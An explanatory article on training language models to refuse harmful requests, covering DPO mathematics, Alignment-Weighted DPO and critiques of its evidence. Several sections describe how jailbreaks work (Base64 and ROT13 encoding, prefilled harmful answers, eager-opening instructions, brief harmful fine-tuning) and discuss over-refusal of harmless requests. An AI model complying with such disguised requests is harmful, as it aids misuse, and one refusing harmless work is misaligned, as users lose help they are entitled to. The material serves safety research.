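# Preference optimisation that scores safety reasoning and the final answer separately

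## How models are trained to refuse, and how preference optimisation works

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of documents. The resulting model will continue a request for a weapon recipe much as it continues any other text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that answers questions and declines some of them. Many assistants now also write out reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning may include an assessment of whether the request is harmful. A family of recent training objectives scores this assessment and the answer separately, in the hope that refusals will then depend on the assessment and not on surface features of the request. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) introduced the central example, AW-DPO, which modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely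 used way of training on pairs of better and worse responses.

### Refusal training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example responses. For a prompt $x$ and a target response $y$ of $n$ tokens, the loss that training tries to make small is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to token number $t$ after the prompt and all earlier tokens. The logarithm of a probability is zero for a certainty and grows more negative as the event becomes less likely, so the loss falls as the model comes to expect the target text.

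Refusal training applies this method to harmful prompts paired with refusals that don't explain why the request is harmful. Developers mix a small number of these pairs into ordinary instruction data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that making them about 5% of the training set is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. Hu and colleagues used a larger proportion for the refusal-trained models in their comparisons, mixing 4,000 pairs with 16,000 general examples.

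*RISA* (2026) cites earlier work in which excessive safety tuning made models refuse safe prompts. Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal, and it tends to appear as models become safer. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, models that had only been pretrained almost never refused. Instruction tuning made them refuse reliably but also increased over-refusal.

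Still, much of the reduction in unsafe answers comes from SFT. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tracked the safety of Olmo 3, an openly released model family, through its training stages. The 7-billion-parameter base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the prompts in SORRY-Bench, a standard test of refusals. After SFT, the figure was 3.0% for the ordinary assistant version and 8.9% for the version that reasons before answering.

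Below, "refusal training" means training a model on harmful prompts paired with refusals that give no reasons. OpenAI uses the term more broadly. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) apply it to any training that sorts prompts into safe ones, which the model should answer fully, and unsafe ones, which it should refuse. This includes the training of OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it refuses. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved to rewarding the most helpful answer that stays within its safety policy.

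### Writing the reasons first

In a fairly mild request from Hu and colleagues' materials, a user asks how to cheat on his wife without getting caught. A model with plain refusal training might reply "I'm sorry, I cannot help with this." It could give the same reply to someone asking how to make a bomb, because nothing in the reply depends on what the user wanted.

A model that reasons before answering writes a reasoning trace, then a final answer to the user. Here, the model would note in the trace that the user wants help deceiving his spouse, that the deception is likely to cause serious emotional harm, and that a good reply should decline and turn to the trouble in the marriage. In the final answer, it would decline to help with the affair and suggest that he look at what he finds missing in the relationship. Safety reasoning is the part of the trace where the model weighs the harm and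 decides how to respond.

The thinking trace usually sits between an opening and a closing tag, and the final answer follows the closing tag. The tags let a program split any response into these two parts, and methods that score the parts separately rely on that split. The format is now common. For example, the reasoning version of *Olmo 3* (2025) writes a thinking trace before its final answer. Its developers trained it with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

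Training on written reasons also seems to change a model's internal computation as well as its visible text. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared plain SFT, fine-tuning on reasoning chains that justify a safety decision, and a form of preference optimisation in three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on reasoning chains produced a distinct kind of internal refusal computation in all three models. None of the methods tested combined robust refusals, intact general ability and easy correction.

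### Jailbreaks and how tests count them

A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises a harmful request so that a safety-trained model complies. Hu and colleagues argue that jailbreaks succeed because models refuse based on surface markers of harm, without reasoning about the harm itself.

Their main test is *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024). It has 440 unsafe instructions, ten for each of 44 categories of harm, plus another 8,800 prompts that restate each instruction in 20 ways. The restatements change the wording (into a question or slang, for instance), add persuasion, put the request into an encoding or cipher, or translate it into another language such as Tamil or French.

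The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts that obtain a harmful response, so lower is safer. If 44 of the 440 plain instructions succeed, the ASR is 10%. The ASR depends heavily on how success is defined. Xie and colleagues count a response as fulfilling the request if it contains substantial content that directly helps, even when it opens with an apology or an ethical warning, and they count every other response as a refusal.

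Responses that don't count as successful attacks can include gibberish. Hu and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B with no safety training had an ASR of 78.18% on plain instructions and 0.68% on encoded ones. Caution can hardly explain the lower figure. Most likely the model couldn't read the encoded requests or couldn't say anything useful about them, so a low ASR on encoded attacks is weak evidence that a small model is safe.

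Instead of reading thousands of responses by hand for every model, researchers use a judge model, a language model that scores the harmfulness or quality of another model's text. Xie and colleagues checked such judges against more than 7,000 human judgements and found that a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on human labels agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as well as much larger models. That agreement is decent, but it leaves room for error when two methods differ by a percentage point. AW-DPO also uses a judge to build its training data. GPT-4o scores responses from 0 (safe) to 1 (fully harmful), so a judge's mistakes can affect the trained model as well as its evaluation.

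A model that refuses every prompt gets an ASR of zero, the best possible score, so ASR needs to be paired with a measure of over-refusal. Tests of over-refusal give the model benign prompts that look like harmful ones and count how many it refuses.

### Preference pairs

SFT trains a model only on good responses. Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. For a harmful prompt, the chosen response is typically a refusal and the rejected one complies. Pairs can also come from benign prompts. *How I Aligned Your Model* pairs a helpful answer with an over-refusal, which directly targets this side effect of refusal training.

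Good pairs are harder to obtain than this suggests. In the same project, most harmful prompts yielded no pair because the fine-tuned model never complied, which left no response to reject. The source of the chosen responses also matters. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes first using refusals written by people. The model assigned this text a low probability, and training on it inflated the refusal rate and made the model forget other skills. Using refusals that the model wrote itself when prompted as the chosen responses instead taught it to refuse unsafe requests without these side effects.

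### The DPO loss

The older way to learn from such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It fits a separate reward model that predicts which response people prefer, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reaches the same goal with one ordinary loss function and no separate reward model.

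Their derivation starts from a standard model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model. If response $y$ to prompt $x$ has reward $r(x,y)$, the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ (the winner) to $y_l$ (the loser) is

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. It turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with zero becoming one half. Next comes the RLHF goal: maximise the expected reward, minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far the trained model has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This problem has a known exact solution,

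$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

In words, the best model takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high reward. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, far too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains involves only the two models. Putting it into the Bradley–Terry formula and asking the model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible yields the DPO loss:

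$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\Big]$$

with one log-ratio for each response:

$$\Delta_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$$

$$\Delta_l = \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

Each $\Delta$ is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of that response above its value in the reference model.

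The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the preference pairs. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model under training, a name that comes from reinforcement learning. The reference model is a frozen copy, normally of the model after SFT. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss keeps the policy close to the reference model. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller change in probabilities is enough to make the loss small. Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ by default.

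The sigmoid gives a number below one, whose logarithm is negative. The minus sign in the formula turns this into a positive loss that shrinks as the model improves. Hu and colleagues print the formula once without the minus sign and once with it. Minimising the version without it would train the model to favour the rejected response.

A shorter form helps from here on. Call the margin $m$ the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response more than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model. The loss for one pair is then $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$, and its gradient is

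$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

A training step moves against the gradient, which pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ scales this update. It equals one half at the start of training, approaches one when the margin $m$ is very negative, meaning the model ranks the pair in the wrong order, and approaches zero when $m$ is large and positive. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a cruder method without this factor, the model's summaries ended up repeating a single word over and over.

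Suppose, for example, that the reference model assigns the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected response −123. Before training, the policy is identical to the reference, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. After some steps, the policy assigns −115 and −128. The chosen response has gained 5 and the rejected one has lost 5, so the margin is 10. With $\beta = 0.1$, the scaled margin is 1 and its sigmoid is 0.731, so the loss has dropped to 0.313 and the pushing factor has fallen from 0.5 to 0.269.

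### What a larger margin does not guarantee

Because the margin is a difference, it can grow even as the chosen response becomes less likely, provided the rejected one falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. In their smallest experiments, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes". The network represents "No" and "Never" so similarly that lowering the probability of one also lowers the other's, and the lost probability shifts to other responses.

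The same problem can affect refusals. Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make two already moderately safe models refuse more often, and for over 70% of the prompts both responses in the pair were refusals. The refusal rate instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusal rates rose when they trained only on the 5% of pairs whose two responses the model represented most differently. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general reason to expect some decline: any move away from the reference model lowers, on average, the log-probability of the text that the reference model would have written.

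Other experiments support this. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a small Brazilian-Portuguese model reached near-perfect training scores with DPO but still refused none of 16 held-out harmful prompts. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* found that both the ordinary and reasoning versions of Olmo 3 gave more unsafe answers after the DPO stage than before it, though the stages also differed in their data. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reported better results in Hausa. DPO after SFT reduced false refusals to 11% while the model kept refusing every harmful prompt, but 94–95% of those refusals were in poor Hausa. The DPO loss compares two responses and doesn't measure whether the preferred one is good in itself.

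### One sum for the whole response

A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a response is a product of token probabilities, and its log-probability is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

When the response consists of a reasoning trace followed by a final answer, the sum includes both, and the DPO loss depends only on the total. Here are the figures from the example again, now split at the closing tag.

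| Text | Reference model | Policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen: reasoning trace | −90 | −84 | +6 |
| Chosen: final answer | −30 | −31 | −1 |
| Rejected: reasoning trace | −95 | −101 | −6 |
| Rejected: final answer | −28 | −27 | +1 |

The totals are the same as before, and so are the margin of 10 and the loss of 0.313. But the traces now contribute 12 to that margin and the final answers contribute −2. The model has learned to prefer the better reasoning but has shifted slightly towards the worse answer. A loss computed on the final answers alone would be 0.798, higher than at the start of training. The standard DPO loss does not reflect this, so AW-DPO computes a separate loss for each segment.

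The gradient has the same limitation, because one factor, $\sigma(-\beta m)$, multiplies the push on every token in the pair. If a rejected response contains sound reasoning followed by a harmful answer, the loss pushes against both with the same factor. The longer segment also has more influence, since a 400-token reasoning trace adds ten times as many terms to the sum as a 40-token answer. Some developers divide each response's total by its length, a variant that *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes for an earlier Olmo model, but this shrinks both segments' contributions by the same proportion, so their relative weight doesn't change.

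There is some evidence that DPO can distinguish between parts of a response better than its formula suggests. In a token-level analysis, Rafailov and colleagues showed that the loss can in principle fit a reward for each token. They then inserted a wrong salary and a wrong job level into a summary of a post about a job offer. The rewards implied by a DPO-trained model changed at the wrong words and barely elsewhere, although the model had been trained only on comparisons of whole summaries. So a single verdict per response can teach a model something about which part was at fault. However, the demonstration used short summaries and a model of 2.8 billion parameters, whereas a reasoning trace can run to hundreds of tokens before the answer begins.

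## Evidence that ordinary refusals do not depend on reasoning

Scoring the reasoning trace separately is worthwhile only if reasoning can improve refusals. Hu and colleagues start from the claim that ordinary refusals involve no reasoning. As evidence, they report that they switched off the parts of several models that seemed to matter most for reasoning, and the models' answers to harmful prompts stayed safe. Two older explanations that account for many jailbreaks also do not involve reasoning.

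### Gaps in what safety training covers

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traced jailbreaks to two causes. The first is that developers train a model both to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. When told to open its reply with an eager phrase, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of the test prompts, compared with 6% when told to open with "Hello!"

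They called the second cause mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model gains abilities that safety training doesn't cover. Their clearest example is Base64, a scheme that turns ordinary text into a string of letters and digits. GPT-4 had evidently learned to read it during pretraining, and probably nobody had trained it to refuse requests written that way. On 32 harmful prompts drawn from the developers' safety testing, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3% when the prompts were plain and 34% when the request and the reply were both in Base64. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed at 3%, but only because it mostly couldn't understand the encoded text. Greater ability made GPT-4 less safe here, so Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone would not solve the problem and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they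 protect.

Training a model to refuse one kind of jailbreak leaves it vulnerable to others. Claude v1.3, which Anthropic seems to have trained against harmful role play, almost always refused role-play jailbreaks. Yet at least one of 28 attacks worked on each of the 32 prompts tested.

Wei and colleagues had only indirect evidence because they could not inspect the safety data of these commercial models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) swapped the safety examples used in fine-tuning. This changed which of 3,212 adversarial prompts worked, and the change was larger than that from retraining on the same recipe. Almost all of the extra change fell on prompts from WildJailbreak, a large synthetic collection of disguised harmful requests, and the swap had probably removed WildJailbreak's own training examples. The coverage account predicts this result,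 though the test used only one alternative set of safety data. The result also complicates the case for AW-DPO, whose preference pairs come from WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts. Training on so many disguised requests could make a model more robust whether or not it reasons about them.

A model that fails on unfamiliar jailbreaks may still know enough to answer them safely. In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B ordinary refusal training and then tried four kinds of jailbreak that were absent from its training data. The model often gave a harmful answer when it always picked the likeliest next token. When the researchers sampled 128 answers per prompt and kept the best one, the attack success rate fell by 60% on average. They infer that the model has the knowledge it needs but that refusal training fails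 to draw it out. This test is generous, because a model that answers safely only 2% of the time will produce at least one safe answer in 128 tries more than nine times out of ten. The model's internal states are more informative. Plain harmful requests formed a group clearly separate from harmless ones, but the disguised requests were mixed in with the harmless ones.

Disguises still work in 2026, but much better on some models than others. In the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), attacks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65% across the systems tested. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of prompts in at least one area of misuse. Its testers found many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies can also put filters around their models,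 so these figures don't isolate the effect of refusal training. A low figure could also reflect refusals based on surface features, because the MLCommons benchmark's developers expect companies to configure systems to refuse anything that resembles a known jailbreak, whatever it asks for.

### Only a few tokens deep

The second explanation is that safety training works mainly by changing how a response begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its responses began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When the researchers forced its responses to begin "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. A base model has already learned from ordinary text to continue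 such an opening with a refusal, so safety training can get most of its effect by making the opening likely.

To see whether real models use this shortcut, Qi and colleagues fed harmful answers to a safety-trained model and its base model and compared the two models' predictions at each token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that. A little algebra shows why training can stop there. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a prompt $x$ splits into the probability of its first token and that of the rest:

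$$\pi_\theta(h \mid x) = \pi_\theta(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi_\theta(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can push the product towards zero by shrinking only the first factor. The second factor, the chance of carrying on once the answer has started, can stay as high as before. DPO's margin allows the same shortcut because it is a sum over tokens, so a big enough change in the first few tokens makes the whole sum large.

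Attackers exploit the second factor by filling in the start of a harmful answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat completed the answer 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens, and 57.0% when given forty. Fine-tuning also easily undoes the shallow effect. Six gradient steps on 100 harmful examples raised the model's attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

Qi and colleagues then tried to reduce this weakness by fine-tuning the model on 256 harmful prompts. In half of the training draws, the response began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. The ASR fell to 2.8% with five tokens prefilled and to 4.5% with forty. For attacks that append a string of characters found by automated search, it fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same benchmark. The training examples teach the model to refuse at a new point in the response but contain no written assessment of the request,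 so better-designed refusal training can fix at least some of the weakness without added reasoning.

Later work mostly accepts the observation and tries to explain it. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes it to a weak learning signal after the opening. Once a refusal has begun, the rest follows almost automatically, so later tokens produce small gradients and training changes the model little at those positions. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also blames gradients that concentrate on early tokens, and extends this explanation to SFT, RLHF and DPO. Changing the training can reduce the shallowness. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that preference training in stages suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between tokens 20 and 100. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models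 to reason about safety, also reports a divergence from the base model that persists well past the opening.

A model can also continue a harmful answer even as the signs of harm in its internal state grow stronger. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn partway through a harmful answer, then examined the model's internal state at that point. The later the tokens were inserted, the more clearly the state distinguished harmful text from harmless text.

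### Switching off the reasoning heads

To test their explanation that refusals bypass reasoning, Hu and colleagues intervened on attention heads inside the model. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer has attention heads that gather information from earlier tokens. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each.

They first trained two linear probes on every head, one for safety and one for reasoning. A probe is a simple classifier, here logistic regression, that takes a frozen model's internal activations as input. If it can tell two kinds of text apart, the information that separates them is present at that point in the model. Each probe used the head's output at the last token of the text.

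For safety, the probe had to separate harmful prompts from ordinary factual queries in the Natural Questions dataset. For reasoning, it had to separate correct from incorrect answers to CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Each task had 500 examples of each kind, 70% for training the probe and 30% for testing it.

The safety probes were almost perfect in every layer. The reasoning probes did no better than chance in the first 11 layers and rose to a little over 60% in later ones. Hu and colleagues took this to mean that recognising harm is much easier than reasoning, and that the first 11 layers do preparatory work that later reasoning depends on.

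Next they ranked the heads in those 11 layers by the accuracy of their reasoning probes and selected the top 10%, about 35 of 352 heads in Llama-2-7B. They set these heads' query, key and value weights to zero. Query and key weights determine which earlier tokens a head attends to, and value weights determine what it passes on, so a head with all three at zero contributes nothing.

Finally, they retrained the probes and had the models answer the prompts. The reasoning probes fell to about 50%, while the safety probes stayed near 100%. The answers showed the same pattern. The safety rate below is the share of responses that Llama Guard 3-8B, a safety classifier, labelled safe.

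| Model | Reasoning accuracy before | Reasoning accuracy after | Safety rate before | Safety rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.42% | 23.83% | 100.00% | 99.60% |
| Llama-2-13B | 48.69% | 33.41% | 99.60% | 100.00% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.30% | 32.79% | 97.00% | 98.20% |

Reasoning accuracy dropped by 15 to 19 percentage points, while safety rates changed by at most 1.2 points, and two of the three rose slightly. The probe results were similar for Mistral-7B-Instruct, but the table of answers covers only the Llama models. Hu and colleagues conclude that these models refuse harmful prompts without understanding why they are harmful, and that this makes them vulnerable to jailbreaks.

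### Did the experiment remove reasoning?

The choice of heads is weakly supported because the reasoning probes were close to chance in the first 11 layers, which left little difference to rank. With about 300 test examples per probe, chance alone typically shifts accuracy by about three percentage points. Even if none of the 352 heads carried any information about the right answer, the top-scoring tenth would still score around 54% or more.

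Removing the selected heads clearly did damage, but removing any 35 early heads might have done as much, and Hu and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen heads. Li, Si and colleagues (2026) included a similar control in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, which tested two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Removing a random 20% of neurons left the models' safety unchanged, while removing neurons that mattered for reasoning made them safer. This supports Hu and colleagues in that safe answers survived the loss of reasoning neurons, but it also suggests that reasoning and safety interfere with each other rather than work independently. Because Li, Si and colleagues deliberately kept neurons that ranked high on safety data, their method could not have detected neurons that serve both purposes.

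*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) describes earlier work that identified safety-critical neurons and found that deactivating them harmed both safety and reasoning.

Hu and colleagues' result would also be stronger evidence if we knew that their method could break refusals that depended on the selected heads. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, one of the models Hu and colleagues used. When they disabled the single most important head for each harmful prompt, the average ASR rose from 4% to 64%. This model's refusals can therefore be fragile, so their survival in Hu and colleagues' experiment is some evidence that they didn't depend on the selected heads. But Zhou and colleagues got their largest effects by making a head attend equally to all earlier tokens,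 so that its output was an undifferentiated average. Shrinking the head's output consistently did less harm to safety. Hu and colleagues zeroed all three sets of weights, which amounts to shrinking the output to nothing, so they may have used the gentler method.

Refusals were harder to remove in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), which removed each of the 336 attention heads of Qwen2.5-1.5B in turn without changing the refusal rate. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) notes that language models can partly compensate for losing a component. Refusals may therefore survive the loss of some heads because other components take over.

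A model can have a high safety rate or a low ASR because it refuses harmful requests or because it is too damaged to answer them well. Llama-2-7B's 23.83% on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, is close to the 20% expected from guessing, so the model might fail to give useful help with a crime even when it doesn't refuse. Counting actual refusals and checking that the model still answered harmless questions sensibly would show which explanation is right.

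### What the probes could tell apart

The safety probes' near-perfect results are weaker evidence than they look, because the two sets of prompts differ in much more than harmfulness. The harmful prompts came partly from AdvBench, a standard collection of blunt harmful instructions. The harmless ones were factual queries like those people type into a search engine. A classifier could separate the two sets by topic, phrasing or a handful of words.

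In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes respond to a prompt's wording rather than its harmfulness, using AdvBench and Natural Questions among other datasets. Their probes were more than 98% accurate on the kinds of prompts they were trained on, but a simple word-counting classifier usually exceeded 95% on the same task. The researchers then rewrote the harmful prompts to be harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. The probes still flagged most of these as harmful. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, accuracy largely recovered. Probes on the first layer did nearly as well as later ones on familiar data and failed in the same way on unfamiliar data, so Hu and colleagues' high accuracy in early layers could easily reflect wording.

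When the same researchers asked three models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models classified at least 96.5% of them correctly in every dataset tested. The models therefore had information about harmfulness beyond wording, but the probes relied on something simpler. Hu and colleagues suspect that refusals do too, which is plausible, but a probe's use of a shortcut is not evidence that the model uses one when it refuses.

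The comparison between the two tasks is uneven for the same reason. The safety task involves telling apart two very different kinds of text, while CommonsenseQA involves judging whether a particular answer is right. A fairer safety task would pair requests that share their wording and differ only in what the user wants to do. CommonsenseQA also tests everyday knowledge, which may rely on different attention heads from those a model would need to recognise that a story about a chemist is really a request for a recipe.

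### From plain refusals to jailbreaks

Even if the experiment did remove reasoning and the models still refused, the result would not distinguish a model that matches keywords from one with a robust sense of harm located in other heads. The harmful prompts were of the same plain kind used with the probes. Their wording makes the harm obvious, so a model can refuse them without reasoning by recognising familiar phrases. Only the keyword-matching model should fail to refuse when the harm is disguised.

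Linking the loss of reasoning to jailbreaks would require removing the same heads and then testing disguised prompts, such as the thousands from SORRY-Bench that Hu and colleagues use elsewhere in their paper. If the model resists some disguises by reasoning about them, removing the heads should raise its ASR, provided it can still write a useful harmful answer. If the ASR doesn't change, reasoning wasn't contributing to those refusals either. Even then, the lack of reasoning might not be why jailbreaks work, since gaps in coverage and shallow training can produce the same failures.

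The head experiment also does not show that adding reasoning would help. Testing that requires comparing models trained with and without written reasons. The experiment could then be repeated on a model trained with them. If its refusals now depended on reasoning, removing the reasoning heads should weaken them. There is some reason to expect this change. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that in models that reason before answering, the written trace affects whether they refuse.

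## Fine-tuning on written safety reasoning

A model learns to write safety reasoning the same way it learns to refuse, by supervised fine-tuning on examples. The only difference is that the target text is a reasoning trace followed by a final answer, rather than a bare refusal. AW-DPO starts from a model that has already been fine-tuned this way, so preference optimisation has to fix the errors that remain.

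Write $x$ for the request, $c$ for the trace and $a$ for the final answer. The SFT loss for one example then splits into two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x)\; -\; \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, c)$$

The loss term for the trace trains the model to assess the request, and the term for the answer trains it to reply after that assessment. But the loss doesn't force the model to use the assessment. In the training data, every harmful request comes with both a trace that identifies the harm and a refusal, so the model can reach a low loss by predicting the refusal from either the trace or the wording of the request. Only examples in which the trace and the wording point to different answers could distinguish these two routes, and a well-made dataset has no such examples.

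### Reasons written after the answer

Hu and colleagues built their dataset from the same examples they used for refusal training. The 4,000 harmful questions with refusals came from a version of BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and the 16,000 general instructions came from Alpaca, a standard instruction-tuning set. For each example, they gave GPT-4o the question and its finished answer and asked it to write step-by-step reasoning, in the first person, that led from the question to the answer. If the answer was a refusal, GPT-4o had to identify what in the question was harmful, explain why the model should reject it, and give the further steps that led to the refusal. Otherwise, it had to explain why the question was safe and then how to reach the answer. In both cases, it had to refer to specific elements of the question.

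The harmless examples keep the model from learning that thinking about harm always ends in a refusal, because four in five traces conclude that the request is fine.

GPT-4o was given the verdict before it wrote each rationale. Its instructions define a harmful question as one whose answer contains a rejection. The rationale therefore justifies a decision that was already made, rather than recording how it was reached. In the sample that Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4o to imitate, about a man who wants to cheat on his wife, the opening sentence already calls the question harmful. A model trained on text like this might settle the verdict in the first dozen tokens and use the rest to justify it, which would only move the shallowness of refusal training from the start of the answer to the start of the trace. The rationales also can't correct mistakes in the data. If the dataset pairs a harmless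 question with a refusal, GPT-4o has to explain why the question is harmful.

Even so, adding the rationales to the same questions and answers cut Llama-2-7B's average ASR on SORRY-Bench from 26.0% to 7.6%. Rationales written in hindsight are evidently much better than none, at least for a small model with no earlier safety training.

### Teaching the policy itself

In the best-known alternative, the model reasons from a written policy to an answer that nobody has fixed in advance. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI trained its o-series reasoning models this way. OpenAI started with a model trained to reason and be helpful, but without any safety data. Each training prompt is labelled with a safety category, such as illicit behaviour. OpenAI adds its policy for that category to the model's instructions, and the model writes a reasoning trace and an answer. A judge model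 that is also given the policy then filters the traces and answers.

OpenAI then deletes the policy text and fine-tunes the model on the bare prompt followed by the trace, which still refers to the deleted rules. To reproduce the trace, the model has to recall the rules from memory, so it learns both the rules and how to apply them. A second stage uses reinforcement learning, with the same judge supplying the reward for the answer but not for the reasoning text.

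OpenAI contrasts this with RLHF and with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model grades answers against written principles. Both use the rules only to produce labels. The trained model is not given the rules and has to infer them from many examples of which answers were preferred. OpenAI attributes poor judgement in borderline cases to this indirect learning and to older models having to answer immediately.

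In OpenAI's example, a user asks how to take untraceable payments for a pornographic website so that the police can't find him. He writes the question in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, and tells the model not to print the decoded message. In its reasoning trace, o1 decodes the question, identifies the attempt to trick it, cites the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses. Encoded requests had bypassed GPT-4's safeguards a year earlier, but o1 converted this one into a familiar form before judging it.

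OpenAI reported in December 2024 that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while also refusing fewer harmless prompts. It scored at or near the maximum on many of OpenAI's hardest safety tests and did well on kinds of requests that its safety training had not included. These models are now old. They also differed in much more than their safety training, so the comparison can't show how much the policy reasoning contributed.

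In later work from OpenAI, Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 fully answered the one worded like an engineering exercise, and the parts of the trace printed in the paper treat it as a calculation. When the wording was slightly more suspicious, o3 cited the policy on weapons in its trace and flatly refused. It wrote out reasoning in both cases, and the outcome still depended on the phrasing. This is one pair of prompts, but safety reasoning is supposed to remove this dependence on surface features.

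Yuan and colleagues blame o3's choice between complying and refusing, because it makes the response depend on a guess about the user's intent. For GPT-5 they kept the method of fine-tuning on policy-based traces but gave the model three options: answer fully, give only general guidance that nobody could act on directly, or decline with a reason and some alternatives. The reinforcement learning stage multiplies the final response's safety score by its helpfulness score, so a seriously unsafe response gets zero reward however helpful it is. In a comparison of two models that differed only in this part of their training, the new method improved safety on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, while safety on openly malicious requests stayed about the same.

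### Reasons compared with bare refusals

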